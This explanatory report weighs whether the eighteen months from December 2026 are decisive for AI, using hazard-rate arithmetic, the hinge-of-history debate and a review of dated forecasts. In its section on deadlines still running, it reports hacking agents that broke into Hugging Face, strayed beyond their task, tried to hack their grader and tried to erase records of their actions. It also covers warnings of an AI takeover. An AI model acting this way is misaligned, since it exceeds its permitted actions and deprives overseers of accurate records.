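# Are the next eighteen months decisive for AI? Short-horizon urgency and long-horizon planning in AI strategy

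## What would make the next eighteen months decisive?

Heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, and campaigners for government regulation now often claim that the next year or two will settle how the technology turns out. They argue roughly that AI systems may soon match people at most intellectual work, that whoever controls those systems at that point will shape much of what comes after, and that laws, safety methods and agreements not in place by then may come too late. In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told governments that they had about eighteen months to act. Other researchers expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and think that claiming time is running out leads to worse research and worse law.

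The next eighteen months, counted from December 2026, end in about June 2028. Whether that period is decisive depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what "decisive" means.

### What is supposed to arrive, and when

Most versions of the claim depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some authors set a higher standard for AGI than others, so two forecasts of it may concern quite different machines. A related term, transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) considers AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

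AGI need not transform society, or at least not at once. Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, treat whether it would do so as a question that comes before whether the change would help or harm. They attribute the disagreement more to people's philosophies of technological change than to their views of the machines. Use also lags behind capability. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* calls this lag the "diffusion gap" and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. If the gap were ten years, AGI could arrive in 2027 and most offices would still look ordinary in 2028. The level that matters for the claim about eighteen months is whichever one puts the outcome at stake once somebody reaches it, which this report calls critical AI.

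A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is properly a probability distribution over many years, though people usually reduce it to one number. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance, and the mode is the most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 3% in each year after that. Her mode is 2028, but she gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median is the end of 2034. A newspaper could fairly report that she expects AGI in two years, using the mode, or in eight, using the median.

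### Four claims in one

Someone who calls the next eighteen months decisive is usually making four claims: critical AI has a serious chance of arriving in that period (arrival); it is more likely to arrive then than in later periods of the same length (concentration); the effects of what people do then will last (permanence); and an extra hour or dollar of effort will matter more then than later (leverage). Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

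The chance of critical AI arriving soon can be substantial without being concentrated in the next eighteen months. A forecaster may give it a one-in-five chance of appearing by June 2028 and, if it doesn't, the same chance in each eighteen-month period after that. She has good reason to prepare now, but no reason to expect that 2029 will be any calmer or that people who miss this window will have missed the decisive one.

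Concentration can hold without permanence, because a breakthrough can be most likely within a short window even if little that people do in that window lasts. Suppose spending on AI chips peaks in 2027, making a breakthrough much more likely that year than in any later year, and one company builds AGI that autumn. Within a year, four rivals in three countries have built it too. Governments pass hurried laws in 2028 and rewrite most of them in 2031.

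An outcome can also be permanent and beyond anyone's power to change. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that a period of very high extinction risk would be of merely historical interest if nobody could reduce the risk. He distinguishes a pivotal time from an influential one. A hunter-gatherer who could have set the whole course of human history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time. He had no special influence in MacAskill's sense, because he could not have turned effort into good results. The equivalent in AI might be a training run in 2027 that permanently settles a great deal, at a company that outsiders cannot sway, using safety methods that nobody yet understands well enough to improve.

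Actions taken in the next eighteen months can have high leverage even if AGI arrives much later. If it comes in 2036, researchers who begin their training in 2027 will be experienced by then, and negotiations for a treaty that takes eight years to agree have to start about now. Someone who expects AGI in ten years can therefore be in as much of a hurry as someone who expects it in two, for different reasons. How much leverage differs between near and distant scenarios is an empirical question, and MacAskill and Taylor have since offered estimates.

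The four claims are separate, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A new model's score on a hard test is evidence about arrival, but not about whether a law passed in 2027 will still bind anyone in 2040. Preparing for the window also doesn't require all four claims to be true. A one-in-five chance of something momentous is enough to justify a good deal of preparation, and people who argue for preparation sometimes claim more than they need to.

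### The hazard rate

The hazard rate distinguishes arrival from concentration. It is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use it to study deaths, and engineers use it to study part failures.

The simplest assumption is a hazard that never changes. The chance that critical AI has still not arrived then halves with every period as long as the median, in the way a radioactive sample decays. If the median is *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

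P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

With a median of 5 years, the exponent for an eighteen-month window is −1.5/5, or −0.3. Since 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81, the chance of arrival within the window is about 19%. With a median of 12 years, the exponent is −0.125 and the chance is about 8%. Two people with these medians, which are seven years apart, therefore differ by about eleven percentage points on the next eighteen months, and both give arrival a chance that is low but not negligible.

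If the hazard is constant, every eighteen-month window carries the same risk for anyone who reaches it. The forecaster with the five-year median will face a 19% chance again in June 2028 if nothing has happened, and again in December 2029 if nothing has happened by then. But the event can fall in a later window only if it hasn't already happened, so as of December 2026 her chances for the first four windows are 19%, 15%, 12% and 10%. The coming window is therefore always the most likely single one. In June 2028 she could again call the next eighteen months the most likely time without having changed her mind or made a mistake.

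Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between a five-year and a twelve-year median timeline. An uneventful eighteen months should lower her confidence in the shorter one only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. One missed date is weak evidence against short timelines if the forecaster held them as probabilities, but much stronger evidence against someone who was nearly certain.

The hazard may not be constant, and if it isn't, the median doesn't determine the chance for this window. The table below compares the two constant-hazard forecasts with two invented ones. The "early peak" forecast gives a 30% chance for this window and 5% for each one after it. The "rising" forecast gives 5% for this window, 20% for the next, and 35% for the one after that.

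| Forecast | Chance by June 2028 | Chance in the following eighteen months, if nothing has arrived | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, shorter | 19% | 19% | 5 years |
| Constant hazard, longer | 8% | 8% | 12 years |
| Early peak | 30% | 5% | about 11 years |
| Rising | 5% | 20% | about 4.5 years |

The early-peak forecaster has a long median timeline but the strongest case for treating the next eighteen months as special. The rising forecaster has the shortest median of the four but should treat those months as time to prepare for the dangerous period that follows. Most arguments about timelines begin by asking people for their median date, which would wrongly suggest that the rising forecaster has the stronger case for treating this window as decisive.

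The next eighteen months are uniquely decisive only if the hazard is high now and falls afterwards, or if early action can have effects that later action cannot. One possible cause of a fall is a shortage of inputs. Astral Codex Ten mentions a worldwide bottleneck in computing power around 2028, which could slow progress more than it predicts if better algorithms turn out to depend on ever more computing. If that is right, AI that has not reached the critical level by then may take much longer to reach it. A bottleneck that only delayed everything by two years would postpone the hazard without changing the shape of its curve.

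The next eighteen months could also be decisive if they allow action that nobody can take later, however likely AGI is to arrive in that period. A rule about where companies may build data centres is much easier to adopt before they build them than afterwards, whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2038. But this is a claim about leverage, and it needs its own evidence because a short timeline does not establish it.

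### The hinge of history

Philosophers were arguing about whether we live in a decisive period long before the debate turned to months, but they were thinking in centuries. In 1984 Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. In a 2015 talk he said that, if there is no other intelligent life, this may be the critical part of the history of the universe. He gave no argument for these claims in his books.

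MacAskill, who argued against the claim, calls a time influential to the extent that a unit of resources spent directly at that time, rather than invested for later, does a lot of expected good. He finds two views behind Parfit's thought. On the "Time of Perils" view, humanity can now destroy itself but does not yet have the wisdom, or the settlements on other planets, that would make it safe. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some technology, most likely AI smarter than humans, will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history.

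The Time of Perils view has the same structure as the early-peak forecast, but over centuries. It requires risk to be high now and lower later. If risk will be even higher later, the later period may matter more. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, which makes protecting humanity now much less valuable.

MacAskill's main objection starts from how improbable the claim is before considering any evidence. He treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold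 of statistical significance gives a factor of around three. The arguments about AI and extinction are informal, and MacAskill judges them far too weak to provide the evidence needed. He thinks it more likely that people who conclude they are at the centre of history have reasoned badly, since nearby events are vivid and people who want action on a risk have a motive to overrate it.

MacAskill's example of such vividness is Li Si, a minister of the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states without delay because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The case is less clear than MacAskill makes it. Qin did unify China soon afterwards. Its dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, but the imperial system it founded lasted in some form until 1912. Li Si seems to have been right about the opportunity but wrong about how long his side's victory would last,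 and the rest of his claim is hard to judge.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had addressed a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present critical because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes survival, and its starting probability is so small because the future population would be enormous. If N is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, and N is uncertain, then the chance of being among the most influential million is the average of 1/N over the possible futures. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, the starting probability is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

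Most of the remaining improbability comes from singling out a million individuals among the living. If the question is instead whether this generation will be more influential than any later one, the same 10% chance that it is the last makes the probability at least 10%, because if it is the last, no later generation can be more influential. This removes the low starting point, but a 10% chance of being the last generation is close to what a sceptic disputes. The argument therefore now depends on the evidence about particular risks, as it probably should have from the start.

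MacAskill also argues by induction that people's power to do good, which has grown since 1600 along with scientific and moral knowledge, will probably keep growing, so resources should be saved for future people to use. Mogensen replies that the return on investing may have grown just as fast, in which case the growing power to do good is no reason to wait.

Karnofsky took the other side in *Most important century*, a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that technologies developed this century could end the period in which humans are the main force in world events, and that whatever replaces them could build stable civilisations across the galaxy for billions of years. He gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

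He admits that the argument from low probability is close to what used to be his own biggest reason for doubt, but replies that this century is visibly not an average one. Anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years must place the present among its earliest moments. If people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation some time in the next 100,000 years, any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one. By his own estimate, that is still about a hundred times too low to support his conclusion. He makes up the difference with facts about the period: the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, it cannot keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 8,000 years, and serious work on AI is only decades old. He also argues that some people will presumably live in the most important century, so a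 way of thinking that would reliably lead them to deny it is a bad one.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He calls unusually fast growth the strongest argument that the present is influential, and he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But he denies that such arguments favour people alive now over those of the coming centuries.

### From centuries to months

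That objection has far more force against a claim about eighteen months. Humanity will live on a single planet in 2027 and almost certainly still will in 2037. Its economy will be growing fast by historical standards in both years. None of the facts that mark out the era distinguish one year in it from another. Karnofsky in effect makes this point himself in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, where he compares his view with one on which expansion through the galaxy takes 100,000 years to begin. He notes that the two differ by less than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history, though he grants that the slower view lacks the same urgency for the present generation. His argument doesn't distinguish this century from the next thousand, so it can't help us choose between 2027 and 2029.

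Karnofsky's figures show that the argument about centuries gives little reason to think the next eighteen months will be decisive. He cites a report from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run, that estimated the chance of AGI almost entirely from how long people had been trying, how much they had invested, and their lack of success so far. Its best guess in 2021 was 8% by 2036. Assuming a constant hazard, that is about 0.8% for any eighteen months. Karnofsky's own 10% comes to about 1%, and he wrote that the record of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. AI has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are starting points rather than current estimates.

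Someone who was certain that the hinge lay within a given century, but had no idea where, would do little better. A century holds about 67 periods of eighteen months, so each has a 1.5% chance. Raising that to the 19% implied by the five-year median takes evidence about fifteen times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. That is a modest requirement compared with MacAskill's factor of ten million, and measured trends in AI could conceivably meet it. But the evidence has to be of a kind that changes from year to year, such as what AI systems can do, how fast the money and chips behind them are growing, and how much of the research AI itself is doing.

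The case for waiting is also different over months than over centuries. In MacAskill's example, resources invested at a 5% real return grow about 17,000-fold over 200 years. Over eighteen months they grow by less than 8%, so the main remaining reason to wait is to learn more. He gives the example of a person who has a 60% chance of choosing well now and would have an 80% chance later. Suppose the median time to critical AI is five years and effort is worthless once it arrives. With an 81% chance that critical AI has not arrived by June 2028, waiting until then is worth 0.81 × 0.80, or 0.65, against 0.60 for acting at once. If the later chance of choosing well is only 70%, waiting is worth 0.57 and acting at once is better, so the choice depends on how quickly people learn what works as well as on the timeline.

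Permanence is also harder to establish over so short a period. If the decisive period lasts centuries, whoever comes out ahead has generations to entrench the result, but if it lasts only eighteen months, choices made between December 2026 and June 2028 have to become permanent almost as soon as people make them. That is less time than most governments need for a major law. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force.

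## Who has set such deadlines, and what happened when they passed?

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic told governments to "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and warned that the window for preventing risks before they appeared was closing fast. The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026. Anthropic had set out its evidence and requests along with the deadline, so readers can now check all three.

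### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's main evidence was how fast test scores were rising. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from public software projects that a model has to fix by writing code. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them in October 2023, a rival system, Devin, solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic also wrote that its testers had found current models useful for many tasks in cyber attacks. It cited a finding by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, that several models answered science questions about as well as people with doctorates.

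The coding figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, though it was still very large. Claude 2's score comes from the full SWE-bench set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which reviewers had removed many faulty problems. A more serious problem is that fixing software and answering biology questions are different tasks from attacking software and growing a pathogen. Anthropic acknowledged part of this, describing the help that models gave with such weapons, beyond what existing software and the internet provided, as still relatively small but growing rapidly.

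Anthropic did not derive the figure of eighteen months, and none of these numbers implies it. Anthropic noted that about a year earlier it had warned of real risks within two to three years, in cyber security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That put the danger between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and the eighteen-month deadline falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic also said that governments that delayed might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress and still failed to prevent harm. Test scores are not evidence for this claim, which is about how well governments legislate under pressure.

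Anthropic's proposal was modest. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal policy that required stronger safeguards once a model reached a stated level of capability. It wanted governments to make companies publish such policies, along with the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, and to find a way to check that the published statements were true. Because a company could publish a weak policy, Anthropic also wanted incentives to write effective ones. It wanted the rules to be short and narrowly aimed at catastrophic risks. In the United States, it preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it proposed state laws as a backstop. It hoped a framework would be agreed within a year.

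### What had happened by 30 April 2026

In cyber security, the forecast held up well. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models of this class could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He was judging his company's forecast by its own product, so his assessment calls for some caution. But few people now dispute that AI is useful to hackers.

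The biology forecast is harder to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards under its scaling policy, to a new model, and in July OpenAI rated one of its own systems "High" for biological risk. Both companies described these steps as precautions, taken because they could no longer rule out that a model would help an untrained person make a weapon. They had not shown that it would. In June 2026, with a few months of the original two to three years left, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones, so by his own account they had not clearly arrived.

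The states did better than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a month before the end of the one year that Anthropic had hoped for. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. In Europe, duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

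The deadline probably explains little of this. The European Union had adopted its AI Act months before Anthropic's post. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but asked a group of experts for advice, so the state would probably have returned to the subject anyway. Anthropic did support SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, and may have helped them pass.

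SB 53 gave Anthropic most of the transparency it had asked for but much less of the rest, because the law lets companies choose their own safety standards and requires no outside audit of whether they meet them. Congress passed nothing comparable. The main federal achievement of the period was to leave states able to regulate AI in the absence of a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

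Legislators continued to work on AI after the deadline passed. Illinois and California both legislated on it after April 2026. By September a bipartisan bill was gaining support in the US Senate, according to Semafor, and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing one to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pause AI development. Amodei's June essay, published about six weeks after the date by which his company had told policymakers to act, ends with a section called "A window of opportunity". He argues there that clear evidence of risk, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act.

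In a narrower sense the window did close, because Anthropic had written of *proactive* prevention, and after Mythos nobody could regulate AI's use in hacking before the danger appeared. But Mythos also made regulation politically easier. Amodei refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He now thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of missing the real dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own scaling policy, where, he says, following a rigid list of safety requirements could easily mean spending 95% of the effort on things that turn out to matter very little.

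This weakens the argument for the original deadline. In 2024 Anthropic stressed that laws passed late would be bad, but in 2026 Amodei stressed that laws passed early might have been bad. He also complains that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology, and both of his points could be true. If they are, the best period for legislating is short and hard to recognise in advance, and a date announced eighteen months ahead is unlikely to fall within it.

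### Other dated claims

Others besides Anthropic have named dates. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might escape human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has also named a date.

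| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Laboratories should "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | About September 2023, if the pause had begun at once | No pause |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Open |
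| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed in general; reported at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | End of 2027 | Open; progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open; no effect on the labour market as a whole by July 2026 |

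Most of these dates have not yet passed. People who say that AI forecasters have a long record of failed deadlines are mostly thinking of older predictions or of forecasts that are not due for another year.

The pause letter doesn't really belong among the failed deadlines, because its six months were the length of a proposed pause. Its signatories did not claim that it would be too late to act in October 2023. The letter did fail as a request. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that it "had no impact on the pace of the industry". The institute behind the letter later made a demand with no date attached. It gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public supports it.

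Amodei's dates have moved less than one might expect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, though it might take much longer. In June he wrote that AI would probably reach that level if it kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". Between February 2025 and June 2026, the far end of his range moved by about six months, from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028. If the hazard, in section 1's terms, is high and roughly constant, "a year or two" can remain an honest forecast for some time, but not indefinitely.

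News coverage often drops the hedges from these forecasts, so people can remember a stronger claim than the forecaster made. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in the January essay that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likewise reported that he strongly believed the change would come within a year or two. Suleyman spoke of *most* tasks in jobs such as law and accounting, but Fortune's headline said he gave it eighteen months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI".

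### AI 2027 and its grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's claims about 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, the forecasters estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined figure was about 0.65, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

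Individual predictions varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew as fast as in one central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph the group had published with an error in it.

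The forecasters graded themselves and chose how to average the scores. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and their decision not to do so is some reason to trust them.

The start of 2027 was about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the takeoff from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group arrived at a takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full automation of coding was later still, at 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the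 early 2030s. The group had set *AI 2027* in a year close to the mode of its members' forecasts, which is why the scenario's events come earlier than they mostly expected.

The group then reversed direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), every forecaster in the group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. They calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

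*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that other experts moved their dates towards 2027 in the same month. These changes may be right, but they rest heavily on one estimate, and METR's researchers said they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters warn of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion. They were responding to evidence when they moved their expected date out by years during 2025 and back again by late 2026, but changes that large also show that no one should rely much on a single predicted year.

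### Capabilities, consequences and windows

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have the best record. They have tended to run early by months or a few years, but have usually been right about the direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that shows the same tendency. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. Even Amodei's claim about code came true at Anthropic, which is about as favourable a place for it as exists. Axios reported in January 2026, four months after his deadline, that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products.

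Forecasts of AI's consequences have been less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities, and have erred in both directions. Fortune calls Amodei largely accurate on the arrival of certain capabilities but not always prescient about their impacts. Forecasters in the survey underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. So far, little evidence supports the dramatic forecasts about jobs. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reported in July 2026 that no study had shown a significant effect on the labour market as a whole. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve Board did find about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than they would have expected over three years, but warned against counting them all as lost. Suleyman's deadline is still eight months away. Many firms take longer than that to change their accounting software, and to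 meet the deadline they would have to reorganise most of their office work.

Amodei himself allows for this delay. He thinks human-level AI may arrive that soon, but he expects adoption to lag enough that AI displaces only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows a similar split in Aschenbrenner's essays, whose predictions about what machines would do held up better than those about what companies and governments would do with them. The post leaves "AGI by 2027" open because AI was strong at coding but had not yet been shown to carry out research from start to finish. It marks as wrong his claim that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind at a fraction of the price. The US government had not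 launched the AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028, though that date has not passed either.

Claims that a window is closing are the hardest kind to check, because doing so requires knowing how well the same action would have worked before and after the date. Governments could still pass laws after April 2026, but nobody yet knows whether those laws will work as well as earlier ones would have. Such claims also tend to gain credibility from accurate forecasts of capability. Anthropic was roughly right about hacking, but that doesn't show it was right about the window.

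### Deadlines still running

Several new deadlines fall inside the eighteen months to June 2028. Many of them draw on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to erase the records of what they had done.

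Amodei (2026) gives the attack as one of two reasons to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. His other reason is that AI has been helping to build its successors since the summer, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress.

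The botnet warning is more precise than most, but it will still be hard to judge. Amodei says only that a swarm could have this ability, so a year without such an attack wouldn't show that he was wrong. Evidence against him could come from a test in 2027 in which the best available agents fail to spread through a well-defended copy of a large network.

He also argues that delay is worth more now than it used to be. He thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant faults, so he thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He treats the deadline as something people can move. If critical AI would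 otherwise arrive in early 2028, coordinated slowing might put it off until 2029 or 2030. Amodei followed the essay in November with another on what AI laws should contain, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*. By then, his company was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

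Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave Congress even less time. NDTV Profit, relaying an NBC report, describes a private briefing in September 2026 at which someone asked him how much time lawmakers had left. His answer was "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He pointed out that the predicted wait for superintelligence had shrunk from thirty or fifty years to ten or twenty, and now to a few. He also said that AI was designing better AI and called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

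It isn't entirely clear what the year refers to. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish account of the same report, puts the words right after his remark that many researchers expect superintelligence within a few years, so they seem to refer to when it will arrive. It also reports him saying that perhaps only a year remains to put safeguards in place. If he meant the time left for lawmakers, he could be right even if superintelligence takes until 2030, since laws need time to work. If he meant the arrival of superintelligence, we can fairly test his prediction at the end of 2027.

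Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, which gives his warning some extra weight. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November Christiano was describing a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months and calling for a pause until alignment and security had improved. Mowshowitz thinks some people have now moved their dates too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

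Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) considers a much longer period. The statement, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers as of July 2026, including sixteen Nobel laureates, says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It is four sentences long, according to Global News' *'We must act now' on AI's economic impacts, says economists*. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, without naming any particular measure or setting a deadline for one.

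The Decoder nonetheless ran its report under a headline about a window that was "closing fast". The signatories gave different reasons for acting. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, said that AI was advancing far faster than economists' understanding of its effects, and Tom Cunningham, another organiser, compared the situation to driving in fog. These are reasons to begin research and build institutions early, because both take years, and they would be nearly as good if AI turned out to need the whole decade. An economist could consistently sign the statement and expect the next eighteen months to be fairly ordinary.

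### What a missed deadline shows

In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 ends without critical AI, some people will declare everyone who took the possibility seriously discredited. He objects in advance. If a forecaster's probabilities are good, half of the events she forecasts will still come later than her median dates. He compares her to Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of beating Donald Trump when others gave her 99%. A Clinton win would have been only weak evidence for the more confident forecasts, since they made it just 1.4 times or so as likely as Silver's did.

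The same arithmetic works for AI. A sceptic might give critical AI a 5% chance in 2027, a worried forecaster 60% and a campaigner 95%. The chance of a year without it is then 95% for the sceptic, 40% for the forecaster and 5% for the campaigner. After such a year, someone who began evenly split between the sceptic and the forecaster should favour the sceptic by about 70% to 30%, and someone who began evenly split between the sceptic and the campaigner should favour the sceptic by 95% to 5%. The forecaster would have lost a fair amount of credibility, more than Silver would have, and the campaigner would have lost nearly all of it.

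Repeated misses count against a forecaster, but only slowly if the forecaster was cautious. Someone who gives every eighteen-month window a 19% chance of AGI should expect four in a row, or six years, to pass without it about 43% of the time, compared with about 6% for someone who gives every window 50%. It therefore matters that forecasters write down a probability along with the date. "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" is almost impossible to refute, so the speaker deserves little credit if AGI arrives on time.

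A missed date also does not mean that the danger was imaginary or that preparing for it was a waste. If California's incident reports turn out to be useful in 2031, SB 53 will have been worth passing in 2025 even though the deadline Anthropic attached to it was wrong.

People who issue warnings can also argue that the warning worked, and sometimes they are right. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent very large sums repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong when the date changed. How much the repairs achieved is still hard to know, because several countries that had done far less also had few problems. Such comparisons are the right kind of test, because crediting a warning with preventing harm requires evidence that somebody acted differently because of it and some reason to think the harm would otherwise have occurred.

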